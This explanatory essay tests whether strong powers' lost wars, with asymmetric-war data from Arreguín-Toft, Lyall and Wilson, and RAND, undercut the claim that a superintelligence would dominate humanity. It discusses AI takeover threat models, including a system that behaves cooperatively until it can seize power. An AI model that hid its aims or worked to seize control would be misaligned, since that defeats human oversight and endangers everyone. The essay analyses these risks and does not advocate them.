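# Lost wars of strong powers as evidence on whether superior AI would dominate humanity

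## The claim that superior AI would dominate, and the objection from lost wars

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect that a system far more capable than humans could take control of the world, whatever humans did to stop it. Skeptics reply that great superiority has often failed to bring control. As evidence, they point out that strong states have often lost wars to much weaker opponents. The United States, for example, fought for years in Vietnam and Afghanistan and withdrew from both, and in each country the side it had fought took the capital.

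The dispute joins two largely separate subjects. AI theorists have reasoned about competition between minds of very unequal ability, while political scientists have studied wars between sides of very unequal strength, mostly without considering AI.

### Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

A superintelligence is a still-hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans and human organisations at nearly all mental work, including planning and research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the term common, defined it more loosely as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His definition excludes programs that excel at only one thing, such as a chess engine that no human can beat but that cannot plan a harvest or a war.

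The definition includes organisations because they are what fight wars. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of John von Neumann, an exceptionally able scientist, did not make the work quick. An AI somewhat smarter than any single person could still be far less capable than a state.

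Bostrom also supplied the debate's other key term, "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority, in technology and in other respects, to let its holder "achieve complete world domination". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his book, reduces the central claim to the proposition that a system with enough intelligence compared with its rivals gains a decisive strategic advantage and can then decide the world's future. "Systems" here covers people, governments and computers. The usual route to such a lead is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design, the improved version does so faster still, and everyone else falls behind.

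Another objection in the critique is that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. This complicates the comparison with wars, because without a number for "enough intelligence", nobody can check whether the gap between two armies' planners was large or small on the scale that matters.

A decisive lead can start small. Bostrom imagines a project that takes nine months to bring an AI from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. When that project finishes, a rival that started six months later is still three months short of the self-improvement stage. What counts as a decisive lead also depends on the era. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum (the effective altruism movement's discussion site), notes that a technology that would have let its owner conquer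 the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Nobody can list the steps by which a superintelligence would win, and people who expect it to win do not think they need to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, illustrated this reasoning with a chess example in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. A weak player watches Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, play a lesser grandmaster. The onlooker can only guess at "the best move", and would make the same guess for either man. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can still make a testable prediction that Kasparov will probably win.

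Yudkowsky's everyday example is being driven to the airport in a strange city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but can still count on arriving, because he believes that the driver wants to get there, plans well enough, and knows the roads.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the logic stricter with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, its opponent assigns a probability to every legal option. An opponent with no insight would give each of twenty legal moves 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The opponent's forecasts of each move are then identical for the two programs, yet any competent player expects to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. If RandomBlue makes an unexpected move, it is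 probably a blunder and the opponent's hopes rise, whereas an unexpected move from Deep Blue probably means that the opponent has missed something. What people know about a superior player therefore appears in their forecast of the outcome but not in their forecast of the moves.

In chess, a gap of D points on the Elo scale implies that the stronger player scores about 10^(D/400) points for every point the weaker one scores, with a draw worth half a point to each. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the leading engine a rating of 3700, against a human record of 2882. The difference of 818 points corresponds to a ratio of roughly 110 to 1. The same essay shows a position in which White has extra pieces that can accomplish nothing. A beginner can tell that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until the drawing rule comes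 within range of its search. Stockfish still beats every human, so a forecast that the stronger player will win can be right even when that player has known flaws.

But the argument applies only to contests in which better play is possible. A careful adult can draw against any opponent at tic-tac-toe, and Arbital concedes that the argument may break down in domains that simple and closed. Grace calls the room above human performance "headroom". She expects little of it in some chaotic systems, such as the weather, and more in competitive tasks, where the value of playing well depends on the other side's play. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, though she does not find this obvious. War is competitive but also full of accident, so how much headroom it has is an open question.

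The stronger player must also start from a position that is not already lost. Chess players have a long tradition of evening out a mismatch by removing pieces from the better player's side, and they call this giving odds. The engine Leela Chess Zero has versions trained for such games, and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest grandmasters, has played matches against three of them. Larry Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, records the scores:

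| Leela's missing piece | Speed of play | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Drawn match |

Nakamura had expected the missing rook to help him more than it did. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) roughly estimates that, at the start of the game, a knight is worth about three times as much as one particular pawn, a rook about four times and a queen about eight. The matches are an imprecise measure of how much material offsets a gap in skill, because bullet chess leaves a human almost no time to think. But they show that a material handicap can cancel a gap that would otherwise decide nearly every game, and that the handicap had to be bigger than an expert expected.

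An AI that began with some rented computers, facing governments that held all the armies and power stations, would be like a strong chess player who starts the game without one of their pieces. Nobody knows how large that handicap would be. Grace argues that money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty all help in gaining power, and she knows of no reason to think that an edge in intelligence must eventually outweigh having less of the rest.

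Predicting that the stronger chess player will win also requires knowing what the player wants, as with the driver who wants to reach the airport. This condition is easy to overlook in chess because everyone knows that both players want checkmate. A government's aims in a war are often much less clear, sometimes even to the government itself.

### Wars that the stronger side lost

An asymmetric war is a war between sides with very unequal material power, meaning countable resources for war such as population and soldiers. Each study sets its own threshold for "very unequal". Researchers call the two sides the strong actor and the weak actor based on their resources at the start of the war, so a weak actor remains one even if it fights better and wins. Strong actors have won most of these wars over the past two centuries, but weak actors have won often enough that their victories need explaining,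 and they have won more often since 1950.

Many asymmetric wars are insurgencies, armed campaigns by a group inside a country to overthrow its government or drive out a foreign army. Insurgents commonly use a guerrilla strategy, avoiding pitched battles and inflicting losses over time to break the enemy's will to continue. A guerrilla force can lose most of its fights and still succeed if it survives until the other side decides the war is not worth continuing.

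In Vietnam the United States fought alongside South Vietnam against communist North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, an insurgent force in the South that the North supplied and largely directed. American combat units landed in March 1965, and by 1968 the United States had more than half a million troops in the country. Their opponents moved men and supplies under forest cover, over mountains and through tunnels, where aircraft had trouble finding them. The United States signed a peace agreement in January 1973 and pulled out its last combat troops that March, after about 58,000 American deaths. North Vietnam took Saigon, the southern capital, on 30 April 1975, two years after the Americans had left. It used a conventional army with tanks, so guerrilla strategy only partly explains its victory.

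The war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, when the United States attacked the Taliban government for sheltering al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September. American forces and their Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power within about two months. The Taliban regrouped, partly across the border in Pakistan, and fought an insurgency against the new Afghan government, the United States and its NATO allies. In February 2020 the United States made a deal with the Taliban to withdraw its troops. Taliban fighters entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, and the last American troops flew out on 30 August, almost twenty years after the war began.

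### The objection and the replies to it

The objection from lost wars is that states with far more soldiers, money and technology than their opponents have repeatedly failed to impose their will, so an AI more capable than humans would not reliably dominate humanity either.

Someone who raises the objection from lost wars can grant that AI is superior and still deny that it would gain control. This is a more ambitious position than doubting that AI will become very powerful. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes another school of expert opinion, the replacement doctrine, whose adherents expect AI to take over many human tasks without letting any one actor prevail over all the others. They don't need lost wars such as Vietnam to support their view.

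Defenders of the original claim make three main replies. First, they say the gaps between the sides in these wars were small because humans planned for both, whereas a superintelligence would be much further ahead of its opponents than any army has been. Second, they say the strong actors had the same human weaknesses as their enemies and depended on people, such as tired soldiers and impatient voters, in ways that an AI might not. Third, they say the strong actors fought for limited aims and could accept defeat, so their losses do not show what happens when the stronger side is fully committed.

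### Three things that "AI would dominate" can mean

People who say that superior AI would dominate may mean that a state armed with it would dominate other states, that the AI itself would take control from humans, or that it would destroy humanity. The lost wars are more relevant to some of these claims than to others.

Of the three meanings, a dominant state is the closest to ordinary military thinking and to the historical cases, because a human government would still be the strong actor. Amadori and colleagues call this idea the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI takes over the research that improves AI, a small lead widens by itself, and the leading state turns that lead into weapons: cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, drone swarms, and defenses against nuclear missiles. It can then neutralise its rivals with little or no harm to itself. *The Manhattan Trap*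 (2025), a paper critical of racing to build superintelligence, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't." The paper attaches a demanding condition: the technology would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. If AI instead spread gradually through many economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state might gain no such advantage.

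The dominance doctrine assumes that the people who build a superintelligence keep control of it, whereas what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine assumes that they lose control and the AI takes it for itself. The takeover could be sudden, with a system that behaves cooperatively until it can seize power, or slow, as people hand over one economic or political function after another. The sudden version looks something like a war. A guerrilla strategy needs an enemy that people recognise as one, and in the slow version there may be no invasion and no obvious day on which to start resisting.

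Amadori and colleagues put extinction and permanent disempowerment under one doctrine, which is reasonable for a survey of opinion, but the two require different things of the AI. According to the EA Forum entry, domination may be much harder than destruction, because a ruler may have to be safe against every present and future attack. An AI that killed everyone and wrecked itself in the process would have destroyed humanity without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage. The United States was trying to keep friendly governments in power in Saigon and Kabul, which required millions of people to cooperate, or at least to comply. An attacker that wanted only to destroy would not need anyone to comply, so the two defeats are better evidence about how hard it is to rule people than about how hard it is to kill them.

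## What studies of asymmetric wars measured and found

Vietnam and Afghanistan are two wars out of hundreds, and one could also name two that the stronger side won. Finding out how often strong actors lose requires definitions of "strong" and "lose", then a list of wars between very unequal sides. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Arreguín-Toft (2001) listed 197 such wars between 1800 and 1998. Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book of the same title extended the list to 200 wars and to the year 2003.

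### Power as people multiplied by soldiers

Most of the cases come from the Correlates of War, a database of wars that political scientists have built up over decades. To qualify, a war had to average at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. Arreguín-Toft left out the few wars in which the two sides' forces became much more equal before the end.

He measured material power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He then halved the strong actor's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and called the war asymmetric if the result was still at least five times the weak actor's figure:

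(strong side's population × its forces ÷ 2) ÷ (weak side's population × its forces) ≥ 5

This is the same as requiring ten to one before the halving, which is why other writers describe his threshold as 10:1.

For Vietnam, Arreguín-Toft used figures from 1965. The United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops. Multiplying these gives 485 trillion, which he halved to 242.5 trillion. North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops, for a product of roughly 4.9 trillion. The ratio is just under 50, which he reports as 49:1 (53:1 with allies included). He concedes that the United States never committed half its people and forces to the war, but he was measuring what it could have committed.

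Multiplying population by troops makes the gap between two sides look bigger than it is in either measure. The United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and about ten times its troops, which gives it a hundredfold advantage before the halving. A side can reach the tenfold threshold for a strong actor with only 3.2 times the people and 3.2 times the troops, since 3.2 times 3.2 is about ten. A country of 32 million with 320,000 soldiers would therefore count as overwhelmingly stronger than a country of 10 million with 100,000.

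The measure also leaves out wealth, industry and weapons. In the book, Arreguín-Toft treats technology as something that multiplies or divides power rather than as power itself. He thinks national income might be the most useful single measure, but the figures don't go back before the 1920s. He accepts that ignoring nuclear weapons, or the difference between naval and land powers, causes some distortion, but judges the effect on the overall analysis marginal.

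Britain and France beat China in the Second Opium War in 1860, Japan beat China in 1895, and Israel beat three Arab states in six days in 1967. The 2001 list records all three wars as defeats of the strong actor, so it must have counted China and the Arab states as the strong actors. They had more people and soldiers, while the winners had better weapons, training or organisation. Some of the weak-actor victories on the list were therefore won by the more advanced army.

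### How often the weak side won

Strong actors won 71.5% of the 200 wars and weak actors 28.5%. These shares changed steadily over time in the book's percentages for each half-century. The win counts in this table are those percentages multiplied by the number of wars.

| Period | Wars | Weak-actor wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 4 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 16 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 15 | 34.9% |
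| 1950–99 | 43 | 22 | 51.2% |

The side with more people and soldiers won a large majority of asymmetric wars in the early nineteenth century but no more than about half in the late twentieth. According to Arreguín-Toft, the trend is the same when the wars are grouped into five-year or ten-year periods.

Forty-three wars is a small sample, though, and the wars are not all independent of one another. The 2001 list includes eight wars of independence that began after 1950 and that weak actors won against European empires. Three of these, in Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique, were against Portugal, which gave up all three colonies after the same military coup in Lisbon in April 1974. Arreguín-Toft grants that colonial wars may be a special case, but he answers that they would have to be special in a way that cancelled the expected effect of power, and this would still need explaining.

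### Direct and indirect strategies

Arreguín-Toft attributes the outcomes of asymmetric wars to how the two sides' strategies interact. Andrew Mack had earlier argued that strong actors lose because they have less at stake, but Arreguín-Toft objected that this could not explain why weak actors win more often than they used to at the same ratio of power.

He divides strategies into direct and indirect. A direct strategy aims at the enemy's ability to fight, usually by destroying its forces or by stopping them from taking territory. An indirect strategy aims at the enemy's will to fight. For a weak actor, that means guerrilla warfare. For a strong actor it means what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, above all through violence against civilians. Barbarism includes reprisals and concentration camps, and also some bombing of cities. He assumes for simplicity that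 the strong actor attacks and the weak actor defends, which leaves four combinations:

| Strong actor | Weak actor | Approach | Expected winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defense | Same | Strong |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla warfare | Opposite | Weak |
| Barbarism | Direct defense | Opposite | Weak |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Same | Strong |

When both sides fight directly, the strong actor should win quickly because it has more resources. A war against guerrillas lasts longer, which hurts the strong actor more because its public and leaders expected to win fast. The leaders must then either escalate, which takes more resources, or look incompetent, and pressure to withdraw grows at home.

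Guerrilla fighters need sanctuary, either in terrain such as mountains and forests or across a poorly guarded border, and a population that supplies them with food, information and recruits. They also have to leave their farms, towns and families in the enemy's hands, so the strategy depends on the enemy showing some restraint. Arreguín-Toft writes that it leads to ruinous losses if the attacker shows no restraint or wants to destroy the population.

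His example of an attacker who overcame guerrillas is the Russian Empire in the Caucasus. From 1830 the Murids, Muslim mountain fighters, raided Russian forts and disappeared into the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians cut down so much forest that by 1859 they could bring up heavy artillery to shell the mountain strongholds, and resistance soon collapsed. But he thinks barbarism only helps win the war, and backfires if the aim is lasting political control. French forces used torture to defeat insurgents in the city of Algiers in 1957. When the public learned of it, opposition grew in France and resistance in Algeria, and within four years France had abandoned its claim to the country.

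Vietnam does not fit neatly into one of the four categories, so Arreguín-Toft treats it as four contests that ran at roughly the same time. In Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign of 1965–68, the United States tried and failed to break North Vietnam's will, while the North defended itself directly with fighters and missiles. In pitched battles between regular units, American forces nearly always won. Against guerrillas in the South, they relied on artillery and air strikes, killed many civilians and lost support. The Phoenix program, which aimed to kill Viet Cong leaders, seriously damaged the insurgency; he classes it as a mild form of barbarism. In his judgment, the United States had defeated the North militarily by 1969, but it had taken too long and American opinion had turned against the war.

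To test the theory statistically, he coded each war as same-approach or opposite-approach and compared the codes with the outcomes. Strong actors won 76% of same-approach wars, while weak actors won 63% of opposite-approach wars. If strategy and outcome were unrelated, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years against 2.7. Outside help does not seem to account for the pattern, since among weak actors who received no help short of combat troops, those in opposite-approach wars were still about three times as likely to win.

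### How many weak-actor victories the theory covers

These percentages make strategy look like the main reason why weak actors win. The number of wars behind them gives a different impression.

By Arreguín-Toft's figures, opposite-approach contests made up 2 of 34 wars in 1800–49 (5.9%), 7 of 69 in 1850–99 (10.1%), 5 of 31 in 1900–49 (16.1%), and 8 of 36 from 1950 on (22.2%), or 22 of 170 overall. Weak actors won 63% of those 22 wars and only 24% of the other 148, but that is about 14 victories against about 35, so most of their victories came in the other wars. Both counts match the article's appendix of cases, which also lists eight weak-actor victories with no strategy code.

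Of the 49 weak-actor victories that he could classify, 35 came in wars where the two sides used the same approach and he expected the strong actor to win. The other 14 fit his theory, and they make up about a quarter of all 57 victories in the 2001 list. The association between strategy and outcome can still be real, but among the classified victories, exceptions to his theory outnumber the cases that fit it by more than two to one.

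Some of the exceptions are the wars that made people interested in the subject. The appendix lists the French defeats in Indochina and Algeria and the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan as same-approach, presumably because the strong actors answered guerrilla warfare with barbarism, which should have brought them victory. It also lists the American war in Vietnam as same-approach, although a note in the article puts that war in the opposite-approach group. Moving Vietnam would bring the theory's share to 15 of 49.

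The theory does not explain much of the trend either. Arreguín-Toft suggests that after the Second World War the great powers built armies for fast, mechanised battle in Europe while insurgents from Algeria to Malaya copied Mao Zedong's long guerrilla war in China, so wars between the two approaches became more common. If weak actors had won 63% of opposite-approach wars and 24% of the rest in every period, the rise in the share of opposite-approach wars from 5.9% to 22.2% would have raised weak actors' overall success rate by about 6 percentage points. It actually rose by 39 points. Most of the change must have come from something that made strong actors lose more often whatever the mix of strategies.

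### What counted as a loss

Arreguín-Toft coded every war in this dataset as either a win or a loss for the strong actor, and he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses. This makes sense if the question is whether strong actors get what they want by using their superior power. But a loss for the strong actor doesn't always mean that the weak actor won, even though Arreguín-Toft uses the word "victories" in his charts.

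The Korean War, the 1965 war between India and Pakistan, and the fighting between Israel and Egypt in 1969–70 all ended in ceasefires without a clear winner. All three appear in the 2001 list as strong-actor losses. If the book kept those codes, treating these three wars as draws would cut the weak actors' wins since 1950 from 22 to 19, and their share from 51% to 44%. That share would still be higher than in the nineteenth century, but it would no longer support the claim that the weak now win more often than not.

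The results also depend on when the coder stops following a war. The Tamil rebellion in Sri Lanka is listed as a strong-actor loss that ended in 1990, yet the Sri Lankan army destroyed the main rebel force in 2009. Afghanistan in 2002 and Iraq in 2003 must be counted in the book's total as American victories, because the four half-centuries contain 198 wars and 57 weak-actor wins, and the overall rate of 28.5% of 200 wars also gives 57. Someone counting after the Taliban entered Kabul in 2021 would record Afghanistan as a weak-actor win. That would raise the overall rate only to 29% (58 of 200), but it shows that a coder who stops early can mistake the fall of a government for the end of a war.

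Coding the strategies required even more judgment. Arreguín-Toft counted a bombing campaign as barbarism, a form of indirect attack, if the attacker went on accepting civilian deaths after its own damage assessments had cast serious doubt on whether the bombing worked. A campaign that is visibly succeeding is therefore less likely to count as an indirect attack, which builds some of the theory's prediction into the definition. In 29 wars the sides changed strategy during the war, and he used only the final pairing of strategies. He argues that this made the test harder for his theory, because strong actors have more resources to recover from a bad start. But losing is a reason to change strategy, so the final pairing partly reflects how the war was already going.

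Souva (2007), in a review of the book, makes a broader version of this point. Terrain, technology, the type of government and the leader's character all influence which strategy commanders choose, and any of these might also influence who wins. Souva adds that the book reports results only for same-approach and opposite-approach wars as groups, so a reader can't tell how often guerrilla warfare failed. This gap is important for judging whether hiding and waiting is a dependable way to resist a stronger enemy.

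Records of many civil and colonial wars lack troop numbers or details of how the troops fought, and 27 of the 197 wars have no strategy code. Weak actors won eight of these, close to their average rate, so the missing codes do not obviously bias the total. But the finding about opposite approaches depends on 22 wars, fewer than the 27 without a code. Conflicts too one-sided to develop into full wars may also be missing from the list.

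### Counts of insurgencies

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, avoided some of these problems by counting only insurgencies, 286 of which ended between 1800 and 2005. They objected that Arreguín-Toft's dataset mixed conventional and guerrilla wars, that its 10:1 threshold seemed arbitrary, and that his comparison did not control for differences such as terrain or type of government. Their own dataset includes wars in which the rebels used guerrilla warfare and the fighting caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 on each side, whatever the ratio of power. They also allowed for draws, in which the state granted some but not all of the rebels' demands.

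Lyall and Wilson found the same decline in a different set of wars, so the trend is not just a product of Arreguín-Toft's threshold or his way of coding strategy. Great powers defeated insurgents in about 81% of cases before the First World War and in 40% afterwards, while other states' success rate fell from 80% to 33%. Great powers did only slightly better than other states in both periods, perhaps partly because they more often fought abroad. Lyall and Wilson estimate that, other things being equal, being a foreign occupier has cut a state's chance of winning by about 59% since 1918.

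Lyall and Wilson attribute the decline to mechanisation. Nineteenth-century armies took most of their food and fodder from the people around them, often by force, and so learned who lived where, who held power and who hated whom. A modern army brings its own fuel, spare parts and meals, and lives on large bases. It has fewer infantry and knows less about the population, so it has trouble telling insurgents from civilians. When it punishes the wrong people, it drives others to join the rebellion. Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation by the number of soldiers per vehicle before the war. Moving from the least mechanised quarter of armies to the most mechanised lowered the expected chance of victory by about half, though the margin of error was wide (a reduction of 7% to 89%).

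Two of the study's other results complicate the usual picture of guerrilla war. Mountainous terrain did not help insurgents, whereas foreign aid and shelter in a neighboring country helped them a great deal. A state's overall material power was associated with victory before 1918 but had no clear relationship with it afterwards. However, material power is again associated with winning in one model for the period since 1945, which uses helicopters to measure mechanisation, so it is safer to conclude only that material power became a weaker and less reliable advantage against insurgents.

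Studies that start later give different rates, partly because they use different totals. In 2010 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, published Connable and Libicki's *How Insurgencies End*. The blog Feral Jundi gives the study's tally for 89 insurgencies since 1934: governments won 28, insurgents won 26, 19 had mixed results and 16 were still going on. Insurgents won 48% of the wars with a clear winner, 36% of the wars that had ended, and 29% of all the wars in the study. Under Arreguín-Toft's rule, which counts anything short of a strong-actor win as a loss, governments would have lost 61 of the 89 wars, or 69%.

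In *A Contrarian View*, the historian Donald Stoker argues that insurgents usually lose. He cites a count by the Dupuy Institute, a military research group, in which insurgents won 41% of 63 insurgencies since the Second World War.

| Count | Wars included | Result for the weaker side or the insurgents |
|---|---|---|
| Arreguín-Toft | 200 asymmetric wars, 1800–2003 | 28.5% won; 51.2% in 1950–99 (includes stalemates) |
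| Lyall and Wilson | 286 insurgencies, 1800–2005 | Great powers failed to win 19% before the First World War and 60% after it (includes draws) |
| Connable and Libicki | 89 insurgencies since 1934 | 48% of decided wars won; 36% of finished wars |
| Dupuy Institute, cited by Stoker | 63 insurgencies since the Second World War | 41% won |

The rows measure slightly different things. Some governments fighting rebels at home are less than ten times as powerful as the rebels by Arreguín-Toft's formula, and some asymmetric wars are not insurgencies. Still, in every count of wars since the 1930s, the side with fewer resources won outright in roughly a third to a half of the wars that ended.

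It is less clear how far the pattern has continued since 1998. A recent article from KKrVA, the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, suggests that weak actors have kept doing better, helped by cheap drones and fast communications, but gives no count of the wars. Its examples include the Houthi movement's attacks on shipping in the Red Sea, where a small force can impose large costs by making a trade route unreliable without controlling it.

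The RAND results also conflict with Arreguín-Toft's account of why weak actors win. He holds that time is on their side, because a strong actor that expected a quick victory loses patience. But in the insurgencies RAND studied, the wars governments won lasted longer on average than those insurgents won, according to Feral Jundi. Insurgents also need outside support and sanctuary to survive, and rarely succeed in urbanised, middle-income countries, according to RAND's 2010 announcement of the study. The two findings on time may apply to different kinds of opponent. The United States could leave Vietnam and France could leave Algeria, but a government fighting rebels in its own country has nowhere to withdraw to. It therefore has less reason to quit, and a long war gives it more time to cut off the rebels' support.

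## The skeptical argument and its premises

In counts of wars since the 1930s, the weaker side won about a third to a half of those that ended. To reach a conclusion about AI, a skeptic needs two further claims: one about why the weak won, and one about whether the same causes would work against an AI. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Sides with much less material power often win wars.
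2. They win because superior strength does not reliably turn into control.
3. Whatever keeps strength from turning into control in these wars would also stand between a superior AI and humanity.
4. So a superior AI would not reliably dominate humanity.

The conclusion is modest, because an AI that did not "reliably" dominate could still win most of the time. Strong actors won 71.5% of the wars Arreguín-Toft studied, and most people would be frightened by a 71.5% chance of an AI takeover. The argument is strongest against the view that a takeover would be nearly certain.

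Premise 1 has the most evidence if "weaker" means having fewer people and soldiers. But wars won by a smaller but better-armed side don't support the skeptic's argument.

Premise 2 is a claim about causes, so win rates can't establish it. A strong actor might lose because force cannot produce what it wants, because it used force badly, or because it decided that winning wasn't worth what it would take. Clemis (2025), in *The Enduring Lessons of Vietnam*, argues that the United States lost because it put military strength and battlefield victory ahead of the other elements of national power. This supports premise 2, since military strength alone did not bring control. But Clemis sees this as a flaw in the American approach to war that the United States should correct. If better planning could have won the war, the defeat is poor evidence about what a far better planner could do.

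Most of the dispute is about premise 3, which extends the argument from human wars to AI. Critics who say the gaps between the two sides in these wars were small accept that hiding and patience can defeat a somewhat better opponent, but doubt that these tactics would defeat a vastly better one. Critics who point to shared human weaknesses also reject the premise, because an AI might not have the weaknesses that stopped the strong actors.

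The reply about limited aims is instead an objection to premise 2. On this view, the United States could have gained more control in Vietnam by sacrificing more, but chose not to. The reply also makes premise 1 less significant, because an enemy that can go home is easier to outlast than one that won't stop.

### Base rates, mechanisms and proof of survival

Skeptics can use the wars in three ways, which need different amounts of evidence. The simplest is to treat them as a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in past cases, used as a first estimate for a new one. If stronger sides failed in 28.5% of past wars, the first estimate of a superior AI's chance of failing is also 28.5%. This argument doesn't need premise 2, because a frequency can guide a forecast even when nobody knows the causes.

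In exchange, the skeptic has to show that a conflict between AI and humanity belongs in the same class as the wars on the list, and that "failing" means the same thing in both. The reply about small gaps directly challenges that classification. The rate at which strong powers lose also more than quadrupled between the early nineteenth century and the late twentieth, so anyone who wants to project it forward has to return to the question of causes.

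A skeptic can instead treat the wars as evidence of specific obstacles, such as fighters disappearing into a population or a public growing tired of a distant war. The overall win rate then hardly matters, because an obstacle that stopped strong actors in five well-documented wars deserves attention even if they won hundreds of others. But the skeptic has to show that each obstacle caused the defeats and that an AI would face it too. Political scientists still disagree about the causes, with rival explanations based on strategy and mechanisation. Some obstacles also apply better to an AI than others. An AI might have no voters to lose, but it could still have trouble finding people who had scattered into the mountains.

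The least demanding claim is that an inferior side can survive, which a single case is enough to prove. A reader's comment in The Argument, an online magazine, gives the example of *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria. Humans would gain a great deal from its extinction but are nowhere close to eliminating it.

A case like this refutes only the claim that the less intelligent side always loses. Even for that, one side must be less intelligent and the other must really be trying to win. Mosquitoes meet the first condition better than the Viet Cong, who were as intelligent as the Americans they fought. The same reader adds that wiping them out would take drastic measures that humans have not taken, so mosquitoes meet the second condition less well. The Viet Cong case has a similar problem, since the United States was not trying to kill everyone in Vietnam.

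### Weisiger on the limits of genius and speed

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) makes the most careful argument from mechanisms. He asks what a state could do in war with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board, and takes no position on how soon it might arrive. He expects real advantages, but smaller ones than people would predict if they ignored how wars work. An AGI could make better and faster decisions than human commanders, and he considers these two advantages separately.

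Weisiger argues that better decisions help less than one might think, because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Each side chooses at random among its options, with fixed probabilities, so that the enemy has no pattern to exploit. Suppose an army can attack through one of two mountain passes and the defender can guard only one. If the defender guards the northern pass with probability *p*, an attack there succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and an attack in the south succeeds with probability *p*. When *p* is one half, either attack succeeds half the time, and no amount of intelligence lets the attacker do better. Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would lose "a significant portion of the time."

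The argument is vulnerable because randomness protects the weaker side only while the options stay fixed and its choice stays secret. In the same example, if the attacker finds a third pass and the defender can still guard only one, the attacker's chance of getting through rises to two-thirds. If the attacker learns which pass the defender has chosen, it is certain to get through. Much of the value of intelligence in war comes from finding new options and uncovering the enemy's plans.

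Weisiger also argues that even good plans are gambles. In 1940 Germany deceived France and Britain about where its main attack would come and sent its army through the Ardennes forest. If the French and British generals had realized this sooner and moved forces there from the Low Countries, they could have encircled the attackers. He writes that an AGI might have found the best gamble available but would still have been gambling. This is a good reason to doubt any single plan, but a side that picks better gambles and can survive losing some of them should still come out ahead in a long contest.

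Prepared defenses also limit what intelligence can achieve. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, so defenders spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time. An AGI that could simulate the battle might find the way through with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects those losses would still be very heavy.

He thinks cyberattack is the area where an AGI would most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. But he points out that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, although Russia has had every reason to try in Ukraine. Some critical systems are also air-gapped (not connected to outside networks), and he sees no reliable way for an AGI to get around that. His evidence is about what human attackers have managed so far, so it is weaker evidence about the limits of an attacker much better at finding flaws.

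An AGI could direct swarms of drones faster than people could respond, or track everything that moved on a battlefield, but Weisiger argues that every innovation leads the other side to look for a counter. In Ukraine, both armies have answered drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. Machines that give one side an advantage become the enemy's main targets, so an army that relied on AGI would constantly need to replace them and would be limited by what its factories could produce. Less capable systems would also provide much of the benefit of speed before AGI arrived.

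Weisiger argues that nuclear weapons set a further limit because they are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. Since a single successful strike could do intolerable damage, he can hardly imagine a rational government trying to disarm a nuclear rival, even with an AGI's help.

Weisiger's last point draws on lost wars. The United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq, but not for lack of military capacity, so an AGI that supplied more of it would not have solved the problem. He does not think an AGI could have talked people into submission either, because no message, however well made, can persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. If people suspected that an enemy's AGI was behind a message, they would probably resist harder. He adds that nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without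 nuclear weapons.

If Lyall and Wilson are right that modern armies lose partly because they can't tell insurgents from civilians, the United States lacked information, and an AI that could follow millions of people through their phones and purchases might supply some of it. Better information would have helped much less if what the United States lacked was a government that Afghans were willing to fight for.

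Most of Weisiger's other examples involve opponents of similar strength. France was Germany's peer in 1940, and the well-prepared defenses he describes belong to capable modern armies. He grants that an elite military can crush an unprepared one in conventional battle, citing the Iraq War as proof. His case against easy victory is therefore strongest for wars between great powers, and he leaves open whether humanity would face a superintelligence as a prepared rival or more like the Iraqi army in 2003.

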